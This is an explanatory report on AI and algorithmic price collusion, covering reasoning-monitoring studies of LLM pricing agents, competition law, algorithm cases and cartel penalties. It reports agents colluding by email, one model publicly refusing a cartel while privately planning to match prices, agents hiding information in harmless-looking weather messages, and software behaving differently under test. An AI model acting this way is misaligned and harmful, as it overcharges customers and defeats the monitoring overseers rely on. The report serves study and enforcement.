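Language models can write out their reasoning before they set a price, so an investigator might look there for signs of collusion. Lee and Park tested whether agents that overcharge also misreport why they set their prices. They ran nine models for 300 rounds in the two-seller market and, with one exception, in a three-seller version.

For the two-seller runs, another language model read each agent's reasoning and listed the agent's claims about causes, such as "my competitor's price affects my price". Lee and Park then tested whether past values of one quantity in the record of prices, sales and profits helped to predict another. The more the agents' stated causes matched the measured ones, the higher their model scored. Lee and Park also compared how often an agent sounded cooperative or competitive with how often it priced above or below its rival's last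 price.

| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Match between stated and measured causes (1 = perfect) | Gap between stated and actual stance (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices but still charged more than the competitive price. An agent's explanation that it tracks its rival's price and aims to protect its margin can be accurate even when customers overpay. Lee and Park found no reliable link between the accuracy of a model's reasoning and its profit index, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

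The two-seller indices are probably too high. Lee and Park's appendix gives profit as 0.183 at the competitive price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, but the correct values are 0.223 and 0.337. This would explain why Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 with one of the prompts, which is impossible because no pair can earn more than the monopoly profit. With the correct values, the indices would be about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5. The conclusion about GPT-5 still holds, and all three models also earned more than the competitive profit with three sellers.

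Sonnet 4.5's low score for causes may be partly an artefact of prices that barely changed. In a typical three-seller run, the model reached a stable price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds. When prices hardly move, the statistics cannot detect how one seller would respond to another's price change, even if the seller's reasoning describes that response correctly. Forcing one seller to cut its price would show whether the others respond as their reasoning describes.

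Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. Monitoring could still have detected the cooperative aims of the Claude models, which described them openly and priced accordingly. But written reasoning can also mislead by mentioning tactics a model does not use. The open models in Tran and Yu's pricing tests mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate.

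### Code, logs or prices

| Test | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Screen | Prices or bids alone |
| Regret | Logs of a seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a plausible range for its costs |
| Written reasoning | Logs of the reasoning, with prices, sales and profits from the same periods |
| Forced price cut | A program that runs, its saved history and a copy of the market |
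| Best possible deviation | The rival's complete strategy and a model of demand |

To test an algorithm with a forced price cut, an investigator must be able to run the program but doesn't need to read its source code. A neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and Hartline and colleagues add that handing over the code could expose trade secrets. They are also sceptical of running algorithms on simulated inputs, because no set of tests can cover every situation and a program might behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did during emissions tests. Starting the simulation from a saved state of the real market makes it harder for the program to recognise a test, but the simulated customers still have to respond as real ones would.

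Tran and Yu suggest two methods for investigators who cannot copy a deployed agent. They can rebuild the agent's market in a sandbox, or they can force price cuts in some real markets and compare these with similar markets without forced cuts. The second method does not require access to the rival's software, but its results would be less precise.

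## What the law forbids

Competition law in the United States and the European Union punishes firms for coordinating with their rivals, but generally does not punish high prices that each firm reaches independently. An economist can test whether two firms would punish each other's price cuts, but a court also has to decide how the firms came to an understanding.

### Agreement and concerted practice

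In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a violation requires an agreement. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat price fixing and market division between competitors as illegal *per se*, without requiring proof that the agreement harmed customers. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by examining their effect on competition.

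Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers *concerted practices*. Since 1972 the Court of Justice has applied this term when firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement. A firm may watch its rivals and adapt to them, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that reveals what either side plans to do. A single meeting can be enough, because the court presumes that a firm uses what it learned there.

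Few cartels leave records as complete as the lysine producers' did, so courts often have to infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. The American standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, mainly because the companies had all stayed out. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the court ruled by seven votes to two that staying out was not enough, and that a plaintiff must also allege facts suggesting an agreement.

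Lawyers call such facts *plus factors*. Suppose two rival filling stations raise their prices from 1.50 to 1.60 on the same Monday. If fuel became 0.10 more expensive that weekend, that explains the increase. If costs were steady, and the first station stood to lose most of its customers unless the second followed, the first station's increase looks like an act against its own interest, which is one plus factor. A phone call between the owners on Sunday night would be much stronger evidence.

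The self-interest factor is weaker evidence of an agreement than it looks, because a patient seller that expects its rival to punish a price cut gains by keeping its price high even without an agreement. European judges face the same difficulty, and in *Wood Pulp* (1993) the Court of Justice held that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation.

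American courts also accept that an agreement can be "tacit", meaning that the firms reached an understanding without putting it into words. Such an agreement is hard to distinguish from tacit collusion, which involves no agreement. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that courts have struggled to define what proves an agreement in these cases.

### The dispute over tacit collusion

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in 1962 that the law should not punish sellers merely for taking their rivals' reactions into account. Any sensible seller does that, and a court could not order sellers to stop. A court could order them to charge the competitive price, but it would then have to follow their costs as closely as a utility regulator does.

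Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, arguing that a high price does not follow automatically from having few sellers, because each seller chooses whether to undercut. In his view, one seller's price increase works like an offer, which a rival accepts by raising its own price. He thought that penalties could make following unprofitable without a court setting prices. As a federal judge, however, Posner wrote a 2015 decision in favour of four mobile phone companies whose text message prices had risen together. An executive had called the increases "colusive" [sic] in an email, but the court found no adequate evidence of an express agreement, and tacit collusion was not illegal.

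Louis Kaplow, who criticised the agreement requirement in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), points out that a law aimed at communication may miss the markets where collusion is easiest. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, for example, a perfectly enforced ban on talking would have kept prices close to cost in groups of four, but pairs would still have charged about half the monopoly price. Kaplow wants authorities to look for prices that firms have raised through interdependence, whether or not they talked.

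That approach requires telling collusive prices from competitive ones, which screens and regret tests often cannot do. The main reason to keep the agreement requirement is therefore to avoid wrongly condemning competitive firms, since a firm can avoid phoning its rivals more easily than it can avoid looking suspicious. Algorithms weaken Turner's objection, because a court can order a firm to remove a rule from its software even though it cannot order a manager to forget that a rival may retaliate. In 2018 Harrington proposed banning particular kinds of pricing algorithm.

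### Software that carries out a human agreement

Competitors who agree on prices break the law whether or not they use software to apply the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, agreed with other sellers to coordinate prices and wrote code that set prices accordingly. He pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015. Britain's CMA brought a similar case, now closed, in 2016 against two poster sellers that had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

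### Competitors that use the same vendor

Cases are harder when each firm deals only with a software supplier. The leading European decision concerns Eturas, whose online booking system many Lithuanian travel agencies shared. In 2009 Eturas sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software so that agencies had to take extra steps to give a larger discount.

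The Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of the cap. But if other evidence showed that it knew, a court could presume that it had joined a concerted practice, even if it had only stayed silent. The agency could rebut that presumption by showing that it had objected publicly or reported the plan to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of giving larger discounts. The case then returned to the Lithuanian courts, which decided the agencies' appeals that year.

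American courts have asked for more. FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the text of an August 2025 opinion, describes a suit by hotel guests against several Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The software recommended room rates at least once a day, and its vendor advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another to buy the software and follow its recommendations. A trial judge dismissed this claim for lack of supporting facts, and the guests dropped it on appeal. Their remaining claim was that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

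The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected that claim too. The judges accepted that the hotels would break the law if they agreed with each other to follow the recommendations. But the hotels had started using the software at different times over about ten years and remained free to ignore it, and the guests did not allege that any hotel received recommendations based on its rivals' confidential data. A hotel could lawfully decide to buy the software even if it knew its rivals used it. The judges compared the vendor to a tax adviser with several hotels as clients.

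They also reasoned that taking advice from the same source does not reduce the incentive to compete. This reasoning has less support in economics. The software tracked rivals' public prices, and in Brown and MacKay's model, software that does only this can raise both sellers' prices because it responds quickly to each price cut. That is an argument for changing the law, but it is not evidence that the hotels agreed to anything.

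The American Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had taken a stricter view before the ruling. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, the agencies argued that competitors could break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differed. They also argued that firms could break the law without contacting each other directly, if a vendor invited them to act together and they signed up. Baker McKenzie (2025) thinks other appeal courts may disagree with the Ninth Circuit. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strict enforcement, asked the full court to reconsider and warned that the decision would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny.

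The other American cases differ from *Gibson* mainly in what the plaintiffs allege about confidential data.

| Case | Main allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson v. Cendyn (hotels) | Separate licences for the same software raised room rates | Appeal court upheld the dismissal in August 2025 |
| RealPage (rents) | Software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents | Justice Department has settled; states were still suing in June 2026 |
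| Kalibrate (petrol) | Stations handed over private data and pricing decisions | Proposed class action, June 2026 |
| Airline Tariff Publishing Company (air fares) | Airlines shared private pricing information through a data hub | Proposed class action, 2026 |

The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025 barred the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and allowed training on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Several states were still suing RealPage and property managers, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026).

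The same report describes the petrol suit, in which drivers accuse Marathon, Circle K, BP and others of using Kalibrate's software to avoid competing. They allege that Kalibrate discouraged stations from undercutting, warning of a "downward spiral", and offered a "restoration" tool that helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at about the same time. If the tool works as they allege, it does what BP did in Perth by raising its prices a day early. The drivers cite research estimating that such software raises prices by about 6 cents a gallon on average, and by up to 30 cents where many stations use it. The research does not show that the stations agreed to anything.

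In the airline case, two ticket buyers accuse Delta, United, American, Alaska, JetBlue and Southwest of keeping fares high by sharing pricing information through a data hub, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*. The company that runs the hub faced a similar accusation in 1992, when the Justice Department alleged that airlines used its fare system to announce increases in advance, then withdrew or changed them depending on how rivals responded. The settlement restricted such announcements. Unlike USWest's coded bids, the fare notices went through a channel the airlines had set up together.

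### New rules for pricing software

California and New York have changed their laws to remove some of the obstacles that defeated the hotel guests. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another firm to adopt an algorithm's recommended price. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data. The law also makes it easier to start a case under the state's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* notes that the drivers in the Kalibrate case sued under California law.

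New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rental housing but goes further. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. Because nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with each other, the law avoids the hardest question in these cases, but it may also prohibit software that merely improves demand forecasts.

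In Britain, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) warns firms that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them that it does. Vendors can be liable too, for example if they use competing firms' private data to advise those firms. The CMA expects firms to understand the technology they rely on, and in some cases to audit its data and methods. In 2026, US Justice Department officials also said that firms should understand their pricing technology.

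The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction. The firm controls the algorithm and is responsible for what it does. The guidelines do not create a new offence, so a case still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

### Algorithms that never communicate

If two firms separately buy or train pricing algorithms, and the algorithms learn to punish price cuts, existing law mostly doesn't apply. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners exchanged no messages and saw only past prices. The nearest human equivalent is two managers who watch each other's prices and adapt, which both American and European law allow. Existing law also mostly doesn't apply if rivals happen to buy the same language model, as long as they don't coordinate their purchases or instructions and the model doesn't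 pass private information between them.

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Nikhil Jain and Meghana Kiran (2025) describe a small test in which two agents based on Google's Gemini chose how much of two products to make. When told to focus on efficiency, the agents split the market after two rounds, with each dominating one product. When told to compete aggressively, they took five rounds to specialise partially. Managers who agreed to such a split would be dividing the market, which is illegal per se, but nobody instructed the agents to coordinate. The evidence is thin, with only ten rounds per prompt, and competing firms may also specialise when each has lower costs for one product.

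Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose their pricing prompts and test different wordings before using them. They also want regulators to clarify when similar prompts create legal risk. A firm that saw its agents collude in a simulation and used them anyway would find it harder to argue in court that the high prices were an accident, though even this knowledge would not amount to an agreement with a rival.

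In Britain, the CMA can also open a market investigation and impose remedies for coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding. This is closer to Kaplow's approach, because the investigation starts from how the market works rather than from what the firms told each other.

### Agents that agree with each other

Some of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed in writing on minimum prices. If managers of competing companies had exchanged those messages, the agreement would have been illegal per se in the United States. Breaking it immediately, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, would not be a defence, because the agreement itself is the offence.

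A program cannot be a defendant, so a court must decide whether its messages count as acts of the firm that uses it. American courts hold companies responsible for price fixing by employees acting within their jobs, even when the employees disobey instructions. Under the law of most states, two programs can also form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. Neither rule was written for cartels of AI agents, but together they make it unlikely that a company could avoid civil liability just because no employee read the messages. Convicting a person is harder, since American criminal antitrust law requires intent.

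In Europe, comparing the agent to an employee leads to the same conclusion. If a court instead treated the agent as an outside contractor, it would apply a 2016 Court of Justice ruling. Under that ruling, a firm is liable for a contractor's collusion if it directed the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Now that the vending results are published, a firm that lets a pricing agent email competitors without restrictions would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a cartel.

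The agreement test can still give odd results. Claude Fable 5 refused a cartel by email but privately planned to match its competitors' prices. Its refusal resembled the public objection that protects a firm under the *Eturas* ruling, and matching prices is lawful. Agents can also hide an agreement. The CMA cites research in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. An investigator with every email might then find no sign of contact.

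### The suit over slowing AI development

AI companies are defendants in a case that depends on what counts as an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the development of their models. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

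In most cartel cases, plaintiffs can see the parallel conduct but have to infer the agreement. In the lawsuit over the AI slowdown pact, they have public statements of agreement but little conduct so far. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

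Much depends on what the executives agreed to. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", which could be an opinion rather than a promise. The plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks. Those contacts are better evidence of an agreement than the public praise, but they could have concerned safety testing rather than limits on progress. The reported evidence against SpaceXAI is weaker, because the policy chief's confirmation did not include it.

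The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's written remark that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They cite Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. However, a company might ask for a waiver simply because the law is unclear.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. But a company that slows down while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, like a filling station that raises its price alone, and this gives companies a reason to act together. In July, senior staff at several of the companies had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure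 not to unilaterally slow" development. An agreement would solve that problem whether its purpose was safety or profit, so the purpose cannot be inferred from the incentives.

A good motive may not help the AI companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low fees would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The AI companies could reply that joint safety standards differ from a ban on competing, and ask to be judged under the rule of reason.

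The plaintiffs must also show harm. They argue that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. If an agreement stops competition from making a $20 subscription worth $2 more by next spring, the subscriber in effect overpays by $2. But the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product. The allegations remain unproven, and the court has set a first case conference for 23 December 2026.

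The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

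Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the authorities to issue guidance. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter could distinguish sharing test results from agreeing on release dates, though it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

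## Penalties, leniency and rewards

Authorities can punish only the cartels they find, so the penalties in those cases have to deter the rest as well. Let G be a cartel's gain, F the penalty and p the probability that an authority catches it. A cartel that weighs only money will not form if

$$pF > G, \quad \text{or} \quad F > \frac{G}{p}$$

The chance of detecting a cartel in a single year is roughly one in five. At that chance, the penalty must exceed five times the gain to deter collusion. A cartel that lasts six years may face a total chance of 62%, in which case a penalty of 1.6 times the gain is enough.

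### Do actual penalties deter?

Suppose a cartel with $116 million in yearly sales charges 16% more than the competitive price, the corrected average overcharge in Boyer and Kotchoni's data, for six years. The overcharge is $16 million a year, so the cartel gains $96 million in total if it loses no customers. *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) describes how authorities would begin calculating the fine. Under their guidelines, American authorities start with 20% of all affected sales. The European Commission starts with up to 30% of one year's sales, then adjusts mainly for how long the cartel lasted. Customers can also sue, generally for three times the overcharge in the United States and for the overcharge itself in Europe.

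| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| American starting fine | $139 million | 69% |
| European fine at the top rate | $209 million | 46% |
| The same European fine plus damages | $305 million | 31% |
| American starting fine plus triple damages | $427 million | 22% |

None of these penalties deters the cartel if its chance of discovery is 20%, but all except the first do if the chance is 62%. Whether current penalties are high enough therefore depends largely on a detection rate that nobody can measure well. The table also assumes that every customer sues and recovers the full amount, although many settle for less.

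Authorities cannot simply multiply fines by five. Engilbertsson and colleagues note that fines that large could violate the legal principle of proportionality and bankrupt the firm. Imprisoning managers avoids the risk of bankruptcy, and their employer cannot serve the sentence for them. In a 2022 laboratory experiment, Miguel Fonseca and colleagues found that fewer cartels formed when managers could be prosecuted personally.

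American law allows individuals to be imprisoned for up to ten years for collusion. In November 2025 a court sentenced Eduardo Lopez, who had run home nursing companies in Las Vegas, to 40 months for fixing nurses' wages and for fraud in the sale of the business, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2025). Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the Justice Department opened nearly 100 criminal antitrust investigations in the 2025 fiscal year and that prison time rose by more than 1,200%, though the size of that increase may partly reflect a low starting point. Pardons make the threat of prison less certain than the statute suggests. Morrison Foerster also reports that President Trump pardoned the only individual charged with rigging bids for an arena at the University of Texas.

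### Why the form of the penalty matters

A penalty that fails to prevent a cartel can still affect the price the cartel charges. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) presents a model in which the price a cartel eventually settles on falls as the damages multiple rises, but does not depend on the size of a fixed fine.

In the two-seller market, for example, sellers facing a fixed fine owe the same amount at any collusive price, so their most profitable price is still 1.925. If they instead have a 10% chance each period of paying three times that period's overcharge on every unit sold, a lower price reduces the fine they expect to pay, and their most profitable price falls to 1.87.

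Harrington also found that a cartel charges more when courts calculate damages from a more competitive benchmark price. In the example, lowering the benchmark from 1.473 to 1.30 raises the best collusive price from 1.87 to 1.89. A lower benchmark increases the damages sellers owe on each unit they sell, so they avoid more damages by raising the price and selling less.

Penalties can even help hold a cartel together. *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) shows that antitrust law may make collusion more stable and so allow higher prices. For example, if a sudden price cut would attract investigators, each member has another reason not to undercut the others.

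Engilbertsson and colleagues tested fines based on a cartel member's revenue, profit or overcharge on 279 students, who sold an identical good in groups of three. Each unit cost 47, and the monopoly price was 73.5. If all three members of a group voted to form a cartel, they could chat about prices, but in each period they had a 20% chance of being detected and fined. The researchers set the rates so that expected fines were equal.

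In theory, a fine on revenue pushes the price above the monopoly level. At the monopoly price of 73.5, a colluding group makes a profit of 702 and expects to pay 390 in fines, which leaves it 312. At 79.4 its profit is only 668, but its revenue is also lower, so it expects to pay 327 and keeps 341. A fine on profit takes the same share at any price, so it doesn't change which price is best for the group.

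| Fine depends on | Predicted cartel price | Average price with a cartel | Average price in all markets | Share of periods with a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 79.4 | 71.5 | 65.6 | 71% |
| Profit | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 78% |
| Overcharge | 63.7 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 72% |

The order of the prices matched the theory, although the overall price difference between revenue and profit fines could be due to chance. Under revenue fines, 59% of the prices cartel members agreed on were above the monopoly price. The type of fine did not clearly affect how many cartels formed, and 47% of detected cartels formed again in the next period. The overcharge fine should have made cartels less stable, because a member that undercuts the others wins the whole market without a larger fine. It raised the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.67 to 0.81, but the chance of another period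 was 0.9, so collusion could still survive.

Authorities base fines on revenue because it is easy to measure, whereas measuring an overcharge requires estimating the competitive price. Engilbertsson and colleagues regard profit as a more practical replacement for revenue than the overcharge. But revenue can also be disputed. In July 2025 an EU court cut Credit Suisse's fine for currency collusion from €83.2 million to €28.9 million because the Commission had used less reliable sales data than the bank had supplied, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Global Cartel Law Quarterly* (2025).

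### The race to confess

*Leniency* gives immunity or a smaller penalty to a cartel member that reports the others. For over 25 years, two kiosks at Himmelbjerget, a Danish tourist spot, divided their trade, with one selling only food and drink and the other only souvenirs. Wilson Sonsini reports that the souvenir kiosk's owner received full immunity, while Denmark's competition authority fined the hotel that ran the food and drink kiosk about $39,300.

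The United States made its leniency programme much more generous in 1993, and many countries copied it. Immunity normally goes only to the first firm to report, so firms have a reason to race. Suppose two firms, A and B, each face a fine of $100 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. If neither confesses, each expects another $60 million from the cartel but has a 20% chance of being caught anyway. The table gives A's expected result in millions of dollars.

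| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | +40 | −100 |
| A confesses | 0 | −50 |

A does best to stay silent if it is sure that B will stay silent, and to confess if it expects B to confess. The two choices are equally good when A thinks there is a 44% chance that B will confess. As in the experiments on cooperation, the outcome depends on trust as well as the payoffs.

Whether A should confess also depends on the authority's ability to find cartels by other means. If the chance of detection without a confession rises from 20% to 50%, A should confess once it puts the chance of B confessing above 17%. If the chance of detection is above 60%, A should confess whatever it expects B to do. If the authority never finds cartels itself, A should confess only if it puts the chance of B confessing above 55%.

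### Does leniency work?

A rise in confessions is not enough to show that a leniency programme works, because more cartels might have formed. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) modelled how the number of cartels discovered should change over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller tested this on every American cartel case from a 20-year period around the 1993 reform, and the results were consistent with both effects. However, discoveries could also fall later if the remaining cartels had become better at hiding. Steffen Brenner found no clear evidence that the European programme of 1996 made collusion harder, but his data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision of the programme.

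In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe cartels that would go undetected in real markets. Maria Bigoni and colleagues found in 2012 that leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but the cartels that still formed were more stable. When informants received a reward rather than just immunity, participants routinely reported cartels and prices fell. In a 2015 experiment, high fines combined with leniency strongly deterred cartels even when the authority could not detect them without a report. Participants seemed to fear betrayal by their partners more than discovery by the authority.

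Leniency has drawbacks that could outweigh these benefits. In the example, two convicted firms would pay a total of $200 million without leniency but only $100 million if one of them gets immunity. Unless confessions at least double the chance of conviction, the expected penalty falls and cartels become more attractive. An authority that spends its time on confessed cases may also put less effort into finding other cartels.

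Cartel members can also use leniency as a threat. A firm can warn its partners that it will report them if they undercut it, and the threat is credible because immunity would protect the firm from a fine. A firm that plans to cheat can avoid both the fine and this retaliation by confessing when it cuts its price. Leniency can therefore strengthen or weaken a cartel, depending on which firm expects to reach the authority first.

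### Why fewer firms confess

The average number of leniency applications per country fell by 64% in recent years, according to OECD figures that Pachnou and Westrik cite. The fall began before the pandemic, and applications were already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015.

Successful deterrence would produce such a fall, but so would firms becoming less willing to confess. One reason to stay silent is that immunity from a fine does not stop customers from suing for damages. Suppose that in the example any exposed firm, including the one that confesses first, must pay customers $40 million. A would then stay silent unless it thought B had at least a 59% chance of confessing, up from 44%. American law limits this problem by letting a firm with leniency pay single instead of triple damages if it cooperates with the plaintiffs. In Europe, a September 2025 ruling gave some customers longer to sue,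 since the time limit now starts only when a national authority's decision is final and public.

Firms may also fear discovery less. Morrison Foerster reports that leniency applications in Canada rose again after officials began making more unannounced visits to companies. This fits the payoff table, in which a greater risk of detection makes confession more attractive, but the account comes from the Canadian authority itself. Canadian critics say that private lawsuits and exceptions for bid rigging on public contracts still discourage firms. The explanations may all be partly right, and researchers cannot use the number of applications to distinguish between them without knowing how many cartels exist.

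### Rewards for informants

An employee who knows about a cartel usually gets little of its profit and may lose their job by reporting it. A reward gives them more reason to report. If 20 employees across a cartel know about it and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

In July 2025 the US Justice Department began offering informants up to 30% of the criminal fines that result from their information. The fine or equivalent recovery must be at least $1 million, and the crime must affect the Postal Service, which helps run the programme. *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) explains that even routine mailings connected with a scheme can satisfy the postal condition.

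The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes the first award, announced on 29 January 2026. An informant received $1 million for reporting a scheme at EBLOCK, an online auction company for used cars. Employees at a platform EBLOCK had bought agreed with another company on the maximum either would bid for certain cars. They also used software to place fake bids in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK agreed to pay $3.28 million, so the award was close to the 30% maximum. The law firm Weil says an official reported a "frenzy" of tips that day, but this appears to be the only award so far.

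Leniency makes companies race each other to report, and rewards add a race between a company and its own employees. An employee cannot claim a reward for information already covered by the employer's leniency application, and a company may have less to offer if an employee reports first. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, who heads the department's criminal antitrust work, therefore urged companies in September 2026 to reserve their place in the leniency queue before finishing an internal investigation.

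### Debarment from public contracts

Governments can also bar firms that rigged bids from future contracts. For a builder that works mainly for public bodies, being excluded from tenders for several years could cost more than the fine. But debarment also removes a competitor from a market that may have few.

Barring colluding firms from public contracts can raise prices by leaving fewer bidders. Suppose each builder's cost for a project is equally likely to be anything from $1 million to $2 million. With four competing bidders, the average winning bid is $1.40 million. It rises to $1.50 million if the government bars one of them and to $1.67 million if it bars two. In the second case, taxpayers pay 19% more, about the same increase the CMA assumes bid rigging causes. If all four had colluded, as in the British water tank cartel, barring them all might leave nobody to supply the product.

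Debarment can undermine leniency as well. If a firm loses its public contracts by confessing, immunity from a fine may not be worth having. Exempting firms that confess from debarment solves this and gives members of a bidding ring another reason to confess first.

### Algorithms with nobody to confess

The ordinary penalties still apply when people use software to carry out an agreement. The legal news service MLex reports Glad as saying that a move to machine-assisted conversations "does not change who is accountable". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the department charges individuals as well as companies, and that "the model did it" is not an adequate answer.

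Software may increase the number of possible informants. Glad noted that engineers, data scientists, salespeople and vendors may each know part of a pricing arrangement. In July 2026 an American appeal court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels. The hotels allegedly gave current private data to a shared pricing platform, knew that their rivals did the same, and nearly always followed the platform's recommendations. Staff at the hotels or the vendor could report such facts. If AI agents agree on prices by email, an employee who reads the messages can also report them.

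When two Q-learners learn on their own to punish price cuts, there is much less to report. Their owners have generally broken no law, so there is no fine that leniency could reduce or that could fund a reward, and no offence to justify debarment. A new law could make the owners liable, but the programs still could not compete to confess first, because they can only set prices. Only a person could report them, such as an engineer who had seen the software punish a price cut in a test.

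Fines and damages could influence a pricing algorithm through its owner or through the profit figures it learns from. A fine that the owner pays years later never enters those figures, so it doesn't affect the algorithm's prices until someone retrains or replaces it. If the owner instead subtracted expected damages from each period's profit, the algorithm could learn that high prices are less profitable. Researchers have begun to test damages on LLM agents in simulations. An owner would have reason to subtract expected damages only if the competition authority could distinguish collusive prices from competitive ones well enough to make the threat of damages credible.

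## Designing markets and agents that resist collusion

A public buyer that suspects a bidding ring often lacks the evidence for a court case, but it can still change how it buys. Chassang and Kawai recommend auction rules that make it harder for ring members to cooperate. Online platforms can also make collusion harder through how they rank sellers, and firms can do so through the instructions they give their pricing agents. These measures don't require proof of an agreement, so they can also work against tacit collusion.

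### Published prices and hidden bids

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices and then give each customer a secret discount. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what customers actually paid each firm for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping that builders would use the figures to bargain. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* that average prices for those grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1% to 2%.

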